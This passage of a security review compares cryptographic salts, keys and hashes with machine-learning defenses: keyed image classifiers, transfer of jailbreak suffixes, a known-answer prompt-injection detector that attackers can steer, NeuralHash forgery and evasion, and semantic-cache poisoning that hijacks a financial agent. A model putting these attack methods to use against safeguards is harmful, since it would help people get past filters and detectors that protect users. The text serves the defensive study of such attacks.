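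The key seeds a random number generator that picks how strongly to scale different parts of each layer's output, so networks with different keys learn different weights. The key also sets a limit on the activations. One key is the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is an activation. For values of zero or above, the rule holds when x is below about 0.28. Another key, 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, allows values up to about 10.9. After training, the network raises an alarm if an input breaks its rule. Because training penalizes activations that break the rule, fewer than 1 percent of ordinary images set off the alarm.

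Shumailov and colleagues built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on a second network with a different key. The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, the fourth column gives the second network's accuracy when neither network had a key and the two differed only in their random starting weights.

| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked network | Accuracy of the second network | Accuracy of the second network without keys | Attacks that set off the second network's alarm |
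|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one small step along the gradient) | 39.3% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 1.2% |
| PGD (50 smaller steps) | 7.4% | 60.9% | Not tested | 0.3% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change that works) | 3.8% | 77.3% | 88.2% | 7.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (allows larger changes) | 2.7% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 95.5% |

The attacked network did badly against most of these attacks, so a key gives little protection against someone who can attack the network directly. Against examples transferred from another network, the keys raised accuracy by about 9 points for FGSM and 6 for Carlini–Wagner. The DeepFool results are hard to compare because the attack changed the images much more when the networks had keys. The alarm stopped more of the Carlini–Wagner examples than the keys did, but these were standard attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

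The keys also have to be far apart, whereas with a good hash function, salts that differ by a single bit give unrelated outputs. In tests on a smaller network, attacks built against the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 worked almost as well against a network with the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6. The first rule allows activations up to about 0.22 and the second up to about 0.28, so the two networks had learned to work within nearly the same range.

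Unlike password salts, the method might also help a manufacturer identify the compromised camera, because Shumailov and colleagues could often tell from an adversarial example which network the attacker had used to make it. For FGSM attacks and two clearly different keys, they identified the right network about 90 percent of the time. They were right only about half the time for the two similar keys.

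### How transfer depends on the attack

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied why attacks transfer between models. For two networks trained to read handwritten digits, they found an average of about 44 independent directions in which changing an image fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. But they constructed another task on which attacks did not transfer between two simple kinds of model, although both were vulnerable. They concluded that defenses may be able to block transferred attacks even on models that remain open to direct ones, which salting would have to do.

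A low transfer rate does not prove that a defense stops reused attacks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways and tested the resulting images on a newly trained network of the same type. Under a limit on the change to each pixel, the standard PGD attack fooled the original network 99.6 percent of the time and the new one 52.1 percent. In the second attack, Nakkiran chose each change so that ten other networks would still classify the image correctly. These images fooled the original network 98.6 percent of the time but the new one only 0.8 percent. Both tests used the same two networks, so the lower transfer rate came from the choice of attack rather than from any defense.

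GCG suffixes also tend to transfer poorly between different language models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in prompt injection attacks. About 25 to 36 percent of the suffixes that worked on Qwen3-4B also worked on other Qwen models, but fewer than 2 percent worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A defense that blocks reused GCG suffixes may therefore have less effect on attacks that transfer better.

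Vörös leaves other kinds of attack, such as AutoDAN and TAP, to future work. Testing TAP would be especially informative because it builds each jailbreak by repeatedly querying the target, so it does not rely on reusing precomputed work that a salt could invalidate.

### What a salt costs the attacker

Suppose that building an attack from scratch takes c units of work and that there are N copies of a model. Breaking all the copies takes about c if one attack works on every copy, and N × c if each copy has an ideal salt. The salt therefore adds log₂ N bits of work for an attacker who wants to break every copy, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 copies. It adds nothing for an attacker who wants to break only one.

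How much this helps depends on c. Guessing a random password with 128 bits of security is infeasible with or without a salt, but attacking a language model takes far less computation. The automated attack mentioned earlier, which makes about 2^18 queries, would need about 2^28 to break 1,000 perfectly salted copies. A faster attack called BEAST takes about one minute on a GPU, according to the title of the paper that introduced it. If it worked equally well on salted models, breaking 1,000 of them would take about 17 hours on one GPU.

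Real models are unlikely to reach even the factor of N. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many attacks it took to break every model in a group. They searched for a suffix that worked on as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. With ideal salts, eight models would need eight attacks. Eight ordinary models from five developers needed an average of 5.4, and only 4.1 after the researchers fine-tuned all of them on answers from the same model, DeepSeek-R1. These figures are upper limits, because a better search might have found suffixes that broke more models at once. Salted copies of one model have much more in common than models from five developers, so breaking them all may take even fewer attacks.

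An attacker can also save work when moving to the next copy. A suffix that partly works on the new copy gives the attacker a starting point for the search, unlike a nearly correct password. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues started each search from suffixes produced by a program trained to write them.

A password system can generate a new salt with almost no computation, but each salted model must be trained separately. Shumailov and colleagues thought separate keys were sensible for cameras sold to individual banks, but impractical for every unit of a product that costs a few dollars. For the mass market, they suggested several dozen families of devices, each with its own key. A successful attack on one device would then work on the rest of its family.

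Making attackers do more work for each target can still be worthwhile. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains why in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay reposted in 2023. Someone who can break a cipher can collect everyone's messages and decrypt them in bulk, but breaking into computers takes time and expertise for each one. In Schneier's view, the real point of strong cryptography is that it "forces attackers like the NSA to prioritize". The US National Security Agency has the skill to break into almost anyone's computer, but not the budget to break into everyone's.

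Schneier warns that the analogy "only goes so far". Machine learning has much weaker mathematical foundations than cryptography. An attacker who sends a model unusual inputs is also still using it as intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into the computer it runs on. He expected such attacks to scale less well than codebreaking but possibly better than hacking computers one at a time. If each attack takes little effort and carries little risk, an attacker has less need to choose between targets.

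Prioritizing also matters only when the attacker cares which target they break. Each password protects a different account, so breaking one does not open the others. Similarly, an attacker who wants a company's internal data has to attack that company's chatbot, and a good salt would make them start again for each company. But they could get instructions for making a weapon from any sufficiently capable copy, including an unsalted one, and anyone can download the unsalted original of LLaMA-2-7B.

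## Image classifiers with a secret key

A defender with only one model to protect needs a key, because a salt does not help in that case. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy of the University of Geneva describe an image classifier built around a key. They cite Kerckhoffs's second requirement and make everything about the system public except the key. They note that in most earlier defenses the attacker knew as much as the defender or could easily find out, whereas a key would give the defender a lasting advantage.

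### A secret order for the pixels

The key is a permutation, a fixed rule for rearranging an image's pixels, such as the 784 pixels (28 × 28) of a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection. The system applies the same secret permutation to every training image, trains an ordinary network on the results, and applies the permutation to each new image before classifying it. The rearranged images look like noise to a person, but the network can learn from them because each pixel always moves to the same place. An attacker who doesn't know the permutation can't work out which original pixels to change.

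Taran and colleagues assume what they call a gray-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label the system gives to any image, but doesn't know the key or the values inside the system. Under two standard gradient attacks, the error rate on MNIST was 92 to 100 percent for classifiers without a key and 9 to 18 percent for those with one. Adding the key raised the error rate on unaltered digits only from 1 percent to at most 3 percent. The researchers also argued that nobody could find a key of 784 values by trial and error. There are 784! possible orders (784 × 783 × 782 × ... × 1), or about 2^6,410.

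Taran and colleagues tested only part of their threat model. Their attacker can see the system's answers, but both attacks they tested rely on gradients. They mention two attacks that use only a model's answers, and leave such attacks to future work.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) proposed another early design in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, with the secret in the output instead of the input. They gave each digit a random code of zeros and ones, trained a network to produce the codes, and rejected any image whose output matched none of them. They compared the design to an encryption algorithm that nobody can break without the exact key. In their tests, the network rejected or correctly classified 94 to 99 percent of the adversarial examples. These tests had the same gap, because they had built all the examples on an ordinary network without codes.

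### Shuffling pixels block by block

Rearranging a whole image destroys most of its spatial structure, which matters more for photographs than for digits. When AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried the Geneva scheme on unaltered photographs, accuracy was 65 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on ImageNet. Their own scheme keeps the rearranging local:

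1. Split the image into square blocks. With a block size of 4, a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 × 32 pixels gives 64 blocks.
2. Write each block as a list of numbers. A block of 4 × 4 pixels with three color values each gives 48.
3. Use the key to generate one permutation of the 48 positions, and apply it to every block.
4. Put the blocks back in their original places.
5. Train the classifier on images transformed in this way, and transform every new image with the same key before classifying it.

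Two variants change the values instead of moving them. Bit Flipping uses the key to select half of the 48 values and inverts them, so that dark becomes light. FFX Encryption encrypts the selected half with a cipher that turns short numbers into other short numbers.

The best-known result came from the FFX variant with a block size of 4. It correctly classified 92.30 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, and 91.48 percent under the PGD attack when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3 percent of its range. A fast form of adversarial training classified 46.44 percent correctly in the same test. An unprotected model that was not under attack reached 95.45 percent, and no earlier defense had come as close to that accuracy.

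The key behind this result is fairly short. Shuffling 48 values allows 48! keys, or about 203 bits. In the FFX variant, the key only picks 24 of 48 positions, which allows about 32 trillion keys, or 45 bits. The cipher also takes a password, but AprilPyone and Kiya say it doesn't matter and an attacker can assume any password.

They also tested an attacker who has the model's weights and searches for the key. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the model becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. Trying all 1,128 pairs of entries ten times takes 11,280 trials, or about 2^13.5. Against Bit Flipping, whose key also has 45 bits, the search found a key with which 77.76 percent of attacks succeeded. A partly correct key made the model partly accurate, so the attacker could improve the key one swap at a time, which would be hopeless against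 a good cipher. The search failed against the shuffling and FFX variants, where fewer than 4 percent of attacks succeeded.

### Whose key the attacker used

AprilPyone and Kiya also ran three black-box attacks, which succeeded less than 4 percent of the time against the FFX variant with a block size of 4. In their threat model, the attacker "queries the protected model with their key", meaning the attacker's own key, and never sees an answer that the model gave with the right one. The low success rates therefore show that a wrong key is of little use, but not that an attacker needs a key at all.

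This assumption rules out the most ordinary kind of attacker. AprilPyone and Kiya describe two ways to use their scheme. In one, a device such as a self-driving car stores the key and applies it to every image it receives, so anyone who shows the car a picture and watches its response gets an answer computed with the right key, without knowing the key. In the other, an online service asks its users to supply the key, so a dishonest user already has it.

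A later test on larger models left out the same attacker. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) used vision transformers, which process an image as a series of blocks. The attacker in this test trains a substitute model with a guessed key, builds adversarial examples on it, and relies on them also working against the real model, which the attacker never queries. With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, a model with all its weights fine-tuned was still 79.58 percent accurate under this attack. A model fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains about 1.6 percent as many values, was only 0.73 percent accurate.

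Both models used keys of the same length, so the difference must come from the training. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the first layer of the LoRA model had not fully adapted to the shuffled blocks. Replacing a key requires training the model again. LoRA took about 20 GPU-hours, compared with about 60 for full fine-tuning, but the attack defeated the LoRA model.

### What happened when the attacker used the right key without knowing it

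*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), from the same Tokyo group, tests a keyed model against an attacker who simply sends it images. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the scores the model returns. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

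| Model | No attack | Gradient attack made without the keys | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed transformers, all outputs averaged | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed transformers, outputs chosen at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |

The key protected the model almost perfectly against the gradient attack but did not help against Square Attack, under which the keyed model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

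The key was enormous. Each block had 16 × 16 pixels with three color values, or 768 values, and the key could put them in any order. The number of keys is 768!, and

log₂(768!) ≈ 6,260.

A 6,260-bit key is far longer than the 128-bit key of a good cipher, but an attacker using Square Attack never looks for the key. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) allowed Square Attack 2,500 queries per image, and an unprotected ImageNet classifier then got only 1.6 percent of the images right. If a keyed model takes about as many queries to attack, its key provides about 11 bits of security for each image, since 2,500 is about 2^11.

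### Why a classifier's answers help the attacker

Square Attack is a random search. The attacker's program changes the colors in a randomly placed square of the image, sends the new version to the model, and computes the margin, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest other score. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 6.0 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", a margin of 4.0. If the new version gets 5.9 and 2.1, the margin has fallen to 3.8 and the program keeps the change. If the margin doesn't fall, the program discards the change and tries another square. Once the margin drops below zero, the model gives the wrong label.

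The owner's system applies the right key to each of these images, so the attacker can treat the key and the network together as a single classifier. For every keyed vision transformer in the table, there is an unkeyed one that gives identical answers to every image. The two differ only in the order of some weights in the first layer, which computes weighted sums of the values in each block. Suppose a block had only two values, a and b, and the layer computed 2a + 5b. If the key swaps a and b, a layer whose weights are also swapped computes the same sum. An attacker who sees only the answers can't tell the keyed and unkeyed transformers apart, and doesn't need to in order to attack.

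A cipher doesn't have this weakness because its output only has to make sense to someone with the key, who can unscramble it. In a stronger version of the security game for encryption, the attacker may ask for encryptions of any number of chosen messages, including messages that differ by one letter. The results look unrelated, and the attacker still does no better than guessing. A classifier's answers, however, have to be useful to people who don't have the key, and the attacker may be one of them.

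The classifier's scores also have to change gradually. In the formal definition Fu and colleagues use, a classifier is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region if, for any two inputs there that differ by at most δ, the scores for every label differ by less than ε. Users want this property, since a photograph that is a shade darker should get nearly the same scores. But it also lets Square Attack build up hundreds of small changes. If a classifier responded to small changes the way a cipher does, an attacker couldn't use its scores to guide the attack, but the classifier also couldn't recognize a cat in two slightly different photographs.

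An owner can hide the scores and return only the label. This makes the attacker's search harder, but several published attacks need only labels. The attacker in the Geneva threat model could see only the label.

### Choosing among several keyed models at random

To counter Square Attack, Iijima and colleagues trained four transformers with different keys. For each query, the system randomly selects three or all four transformers and averages their outputs. Random selection raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1.54 percent, when the system always averaged all four, to 76.50 percent. With five transformers, accuracy reached 80.08 percent. On ImageNet, random selection with four transformers raised it from 7.37 to 67.01 percent.

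Under the full AutoAttack set, the ensemble of four kept 76.29 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.07 percent for the best model that Iijima and colleagues list from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. MaungMaung and colleagues had called such comparisons unfair because a keyed model, unlike an adversarially trained one, keeps a secret from the attacker.

Using several keys also gives some protection if one leaks. Under a gradient attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 95.65 percent when the attacker knew one of the four keys, 27.86 percent with two, and 0.26 percent with all four. The defense mostly failed with two leaked keys, even though the attacker still lacked about 12,520 bits of secret information.

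The random choice makes the attacker's comparisons unreliable. Suppose the four models give the correct label scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The averages of three are then 0.70, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80. The attacker first sees 0.70, because the system left out the highest-scoring model, and then finds a change that lowers every model's score by 0.02. If the system now leaves out the lowest-scoring model, the attacker sees 0.78 and discards a change that helped. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had explained more generally that query attacks rely on each answer belonging to exactly the image that the attacker sent. They found that adding a little random noise to the input stopped most such attacks.

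Fu and colleagues tested noise of this kind against Square Attack in 2026, on classifiers without keys. Under attack, the ImageNet classifier's accuracy was 1.6 percent without a defense and 46.4 or 53.3 percent with noise, depending on the amount. The noise also caused it to misclassify 3 to 4 percent of unaltered images. They tried three modified versions of the attack, and none did much better than the original against noise. Randomness therefore helps against an attacker who queries each image once, but none of the modified versions averaged the answers to repeated queries.

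### Averaging and resubmitting

An attacker can respond to random answers by sending the same image repeatedly. The ensemble of four models has only five possible answers to any image, one from each set of three models and one from all four. If the five are equally likely, the attacker will see all of them after about 11 queries on average.

Their average equals the answer of the ensemble without random choice. In the example above, the four averages of three models have a mean of 0.75, the same as the average of all four, because each model appears in three of the four sets. An attacker who averages at every step is therefore running Square Attack on the third system in the table, which kept 1.54 percent accuracy. With 11 repeats per step, 2,500 queries become about 27,500, which adds between 3 and 4 bits of work. This calculation assumes that the service returns the averaged scores themselves,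 and Iijima and colleagues report no test with averaged queries. But it suggests that the 76.50 percent accuracy depends more on the attacker not repeating queries than on the ensemble itself.

The owner could use a second key and the image together to choose the models, so that repeating the same image always gives the same answer. The attacker could then get a new selection of models by changing one pixel by an invisible amount before each repeat.

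Noise on the input is harder to average away because it can take far more than five values. Averaging 100 answers reduces the random variation to a tenth. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) show in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the protection depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the changes the attacker makes while searching, and that a large ratio is also critical against adapted attacks. The defender can't raise the ratio freely, because more noise causes more mistakes on ordinary images.

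Randomness also creates a weakness that a fixed classifier doesn't have, since a fixed classifier always gives the same image the same label. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who sends one altered image repeatedly until the model misclassifies it. They call this the "nag factor". If a random classifier labels the image correctly with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. For an image that fools the keyed ensemble on one draw in five, p is 0.8, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 11 percent.

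The attacker needs no scores and no search for this, only a setting where failed attempts have little consequence and one success is enough. That fits someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter better than someone trying to fool a passing car. Lucas and colleagues found that randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, was less accurate against a persistent attacker than the same method with fixed noise.

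Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three randomized defenses owed their robustness to randomness, by fixing the random values and repeating gradient attacks. Two of the defenses did about as well as before. The third fell from 88 percent accuracy to 67, but recovered completely when it alternated among three fixed noise patterns. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because it makes weaknesses harder for testers to find. They accept that randomness hinders query attacks, and it provides nearly all of the keyed ensemble's protection against Square Attack. A tester therefore has to check whether randomness removed a weakness or only made it harder to measure.

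### Fixed rules in place of randomness

Some recent defenses are designed to mislead query attacks without randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a method that changes what the scores reveal about the gradient. It does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it makes each answer take about 15 percent longer. Fu and colleagues change only the margin. An earlier defense also changed only the margin, making small improvements look like setbacks. Fu and colleagues beat one version of that defense by having the attacker also try accepting changes that seemed to be setbacks, which reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 73.4 to 22.2 percent.

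Their own defense divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If the true margin is L and its interval starts at b, the system reports one of two values,

b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b) or b + hτ − h(L − b),

where h is a constant between 0 and 1 and a fixed pattern determines which formula applies. With the first formula, a lower true margin gives a lower reported one, and with the second it gives a higher one. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which applies and so can't tell whether a change helped. In their tests on the same classifier, accuracy never fell below 60.9 percent under four versions of Square Attack.

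But an attacker who knows τ and h can tell the formulas apart, because the first never gives a value below b + hτ, where b is the start of the interval, and the second never gives one above it. Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and h = 0.3. A true margin of 10 lies in the interval that starts at 6, so the system reports either 10.6 from the first formula or 6.6 from the second. The dividing line is 6 + 1.8 = 7.8, so either value shows the attacker which formula was used, and solving that formula gives 10. None of the four versions of the attack includes this step. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the two constants are part of the public method, so the defense hides nothing from an attacker who has read about it. An owner could choose different constants and keep them secret as a very small key, but would then have to show that the answers don't reveal them.

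### A secret phrase in a language model's prompt

Designers have also used a secret to protect language models from prompt injection. In known-answer detection, a system checks untrusted text, such as an email, before the main model acts on it. The system gives the email to a separate detector model, preceded by an instruction to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows. If the detector repeats the phrase, the system treats the email as clean. Otherwise the system rejects the email, because the detector has probably followed an instruction hidden in it. DataSentinel, one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, works this way.

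An attacker who writes an email never sees the phrase. Seven random capital letters give it about 33 bits of entropy, which is plenty when each guess requires another email.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, July 2025) reported a structural flaw in the detector. The detector reads the secret phrase and the untrusted text in a single prompt, with nothing separating them. The method also depends on the detector obeying instructions in the untrusted text, since that is how it detects them. An attacker who knows about the check can therefore write text that influences how the detector performs it. The detector then returns the right phrase, the system accepts the text, and the main model follows the attacker's instruction.

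In their tests, known-answer detection caught as few as 1.5 percent of such attacks, and the main model carried out the attacker's task up to 88 percent of the time. The attack didn't require the model's weights or an automated search. Choudhary and colleagues compare the mistake to early definitions of security in cryptography, which covered only the encrypted message and left out attackers who could measure the device or submit their own messages for decryption.

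A password check avoids this problem because the program that compares the hashes doesn't take instructions from what the user types. Some defenses against prompt injection try to restore this separation outside the model. They assume an attacker can mislead the model, so they restrict which data and actions the surrounding software lets it use. These restrictions can make the system less capable. Data Sentinel instead trained its detector to follow injected instructions more readily, so that it would fail the check more often when an email contained one. This worked well against the attacks tested, but it also made the detector easier to control for an attacker who wanted it to pass.

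## Learned embeddings used as hash values

A cryptographic hash can recognize only exact copies. If someone changes one pixel of a photograph, about half of the bits in its hash change, and the new hash gives no sign that the two pictures are nearly the same. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. Someone searching for resized copies of a known photograph needs the opposite property, locality, meaning that similar inputs get the same hash or nearby ones. Developers can get locality by training a neural network to turn each image or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists.

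Apple planned to use embeddings to find copies of illegal photographs, and cloud companies use them to find earlier answers to similar questions. In both systems, collision resistance must have a narrower meaning than usual, because similar inputs should match. It fails when two dissimilar inputs match.

### The layers of Apple's system

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos people upload to iCloud, its storage service, without learning anything about their other photos. The plan relied on a hash called NeuralHash. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes its two steps. A network with 1.8 million weights reduces the image to 128 numbers, and a second step turns those into 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a fixed boundary the 128 numbers lie on. If the network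 produced only two numbers, an image would be a point on a sheet of paper and each boundary a straight line across it. Two nearby points would fall on the same side of most lines.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review explain the layers around this hash:

1. The phone compares the photo's hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known CSAM. It uses private set intersection, a protocol that hides the result from the phone and lets Apple learn only about photos that match.
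2. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains the hash and a small version of the picture.
3. Apple can open the vouchers of matching photos only if the account has enough of them, initially about 30. This step uses threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that too few pieces reveal nothing.
4. A second, unpublished hash on Apple's servers checks the small versions.
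5. Human reviewers look at them before Apple reports anyone.

The cryptography in the first three steps came with security proofs. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) gives one, and *The Apple PSI Protocol* (Bellare, 2021) describes a second that covers the key sizes in use. Both proofs assume that standard building blocks, such as elliptic-curve cryptography, are secure. But the protocol starts from a list of hash values and never examines an image. Its "no false positives" requirement means that the server learns nothing about a photo whose hash is not on the list. If a harmless photo's hash is on the list, the protocol counts the photo as a true match.

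Apple therefore had to measure NeuralHash's errors separately. In its security review, Apple (2021) reports 3 false matches when it compared 100 million non-CSAM photos with the list. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and set the threshold at 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of that person having at least 30 would be less than 1 in 10^32.

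False matches may not be independent, however. The protocol counts every matching photo, even if several have the same hash, and NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical photos the same hash. If one photo in a burst of 40 matches by accident, many of the others may match too. An attacker can also create false matches on purpose, and calculations based on accidental matches don't account for these.

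### The first collisions and Apple's reply

NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices before the announcement. On 18 August 2021 a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a version extracted from them. Within hours someone else had produced two clearly different images with the same hash, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. With a good 96-bit hash, finding any collision should take about 2^48 attempts. (The exponent is half of 96 because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images.)

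Apple told Vice that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret, and that the second hash would check any matches. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, thought attackers could do little with them except annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images.

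Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, objected that Apple had thought about the cryptography but not about "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". The objection is only partly fair, since Apple had added a second hash to catch images altered to fool the first.

Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean* argues that the collision changed little. One of the two attacks it distinguishes is forgery, in which someone makes an innocent image whose hash matches one on the list of known CSAM, in order to frame the person who receives it. The attacker can compute the hash to match from a known CSAM image. Apple's second, server-side hash stops this only if its errors are unrelated to NeuralHash's. If both hashes respond to similar features, an image that fools one may fool the other, and Apple published no figures on this overlap.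 The second hash nearly meets the two conditions for a good secret, because attackers cannot query it directly and Apple could replace it without changing any phone.

In evasion, someone alters a CSAM image so that it no longer matches. The second hash and the reviewers don't help because only matching images reach them. But anyone could already avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos.

### Deliberate changes to a photograph

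Struppek and colleagues tested both attacks on a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac. For forgery, they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of Apple's list and tried to alter 10,000 other photographs so that each matched one of these hashes. They succeeded with 90.81 percent of them. Most of the altered images contained patches of color, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. The researchers chose the dog hash closest to each photograph's original hash, so matching one particular hash might be harder. An attacker who wants to frame someone can also choose the closest hash from those they have.

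Evasion worked on every photograph and took about five small adjustments on average, since changing one bit of the hash is enough to prevent an exact match. A system that also accepted nearby hashes would not have stopped it, because the researchers could change more than half of the bits in every image's hash with only a slight loss of image quality. Evasion does not require special software. Flipping a photograph from left to right changed about 28 of the 96 bits (29 percent), and the recipient can flip it back.

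Educated Guesswork explains why learned hashes are much easier to forge than cryptographic ones. Similar images have similar hashes, so an attacker can approach the target hash step by step, using partial success as a guide, as in attacks on image classifiers. A cryptographic hash would prevent this search, but changing a single pixel would then be enough to evade detection.

The hashes also leaked some information about the photographs. Struppek and colleagues trained a program to predict from an image's hash alone which of 1,000 categories the image belonged to. It was right 4.34 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

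### Collisions between ordinary photographs

Unaltered photographs can collide too. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two such pairs in ImageNet the day after Ygvar published the code. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) tested NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found the first collision between two different-looking photographs after about 70,000 (2^16) hashes, instead of the expected 2^48. For these photographs, NeuralHash gave about as much protection against accidental collisions as a perfect 31-bit hash. An equally large set of photographs without people had no such collisions. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results.

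Twenty-four of the face photographs, about 1 in 8,400, shared a hash with a different-looking one. Apple's supposedly pessimistic assumption was 1 in a million, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the chance of a false match depends on the size and content of the list. Even at the higher rate, someone with 10,000 such photographs would have only one or two false matches, far below the threshold of 30, unless the matches were clustered. The threshold therefore protects innocent users more than the hash does. NeuralHash also missed many real copies, giving different hashes to about two thirds of the duplicates and near-duplicates in the collection.

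Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft hash that uses conventional image processing instead of machine learning. Its hashes are 1,152 bits long, and two images match if their hashes are close enough. The first false match came after 2^14.6 to 2^17 hashes, depending on how close they had to be. PhotoDNA was therefore about as weak as the much shorter learned hash, so machine learning is not the only cause of the weakness. The researchers note that celebrity portraits are a narrow sample and may not represent real CSAM.

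Apple never deployed the system. In a letter to a child safety group, Apple (2023) said that it could not scan photos without endangering users' security and privacy, and that a tool built to find one kind of content could later be used to search for others. Apple mentioned errors in other companies' scanning systems but not hash collisions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that its current purpose is undisclosed.

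### Stored answers that reach the wrong user

A company that runs a language model can save money by reusing answers. In semantic caching, the system computes an embedding of each new query and compares it with the embeddings of earlier ones. If the cosine similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, the system returns the stored answer without running the model. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" can share one answer. The savings are larger when many users share a cache, but one user's query can then determine what another user sees.

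*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user of a shared cache. The attacker can send any prompt and observe the answers and how long they take, but doesn't know the embedding model or the threshold. The attacker therefore develops the attack on a publicly available embedding model and relies on it transferring to the one the cache uses. The attacker tries to make the cache store a harmful answer under an embedding close to that of a harmless question, so that the next person who asks the question receives the harmful answer.

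In a test of this attack with 50 ordinary questions, about 86 percent returned the planted entry when the attacker could check each attempt on the target cache. When the attacker did most of the work on the public model, the rate was still 80 to 83 percent. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, it was between 78 and 88 percent.

The attack can do more damage when the model is an agent that uses tools, because the cache may then store actions as well as text. In this setting, the hit rate was 90.6 percent, and the agent's accuracy fell from 87.0 to 3.2 percent. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent placed an attacker's planted order to sell 5,000 shares. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately confirmed attacks of this kind on all three major public clouds in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*.

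### A secret salt on the cache key

Zhang and colleagues tested a defense borrowed from Morris and Thompson's password system. Each cache generates a secret salt, a random string of five tokens (words or pieces of words), and adds it to every query before computing the embedding. The salt lowered the attack's hit rate by only 8.3 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the type of cache and the salt's position in the query. If the initial rate was 83 percent, the best version left it at about 62 percent.

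A password salt works because of the avalanche effect, which an embedding model lacks. Adding the same five tokens to two queries tends to move both embeddings in a similar way, so if their embeddings were close, they often stay close.

A stronger secret would not necessarily help. If the operator applied the same secret rotation to every embedding, the stored values would change, but the cosine similarity between any two of them would not. All the ordinary matches would therefore remain, along with any collisions the attacker had prepared. To stop the attack, the secret would have to separate the colliding pairs while keeping the useful matches together, which requires some way to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

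The test also favored the salt, because Zhang and colleagues used the same attack as before. An adaptive attacker could practice with many random strings. An attacker who can check attempts on the target cache doesn't need to know the string, just as attackers didn't need to know the key for the keyed image classifiers.

### Whether locality rules out security

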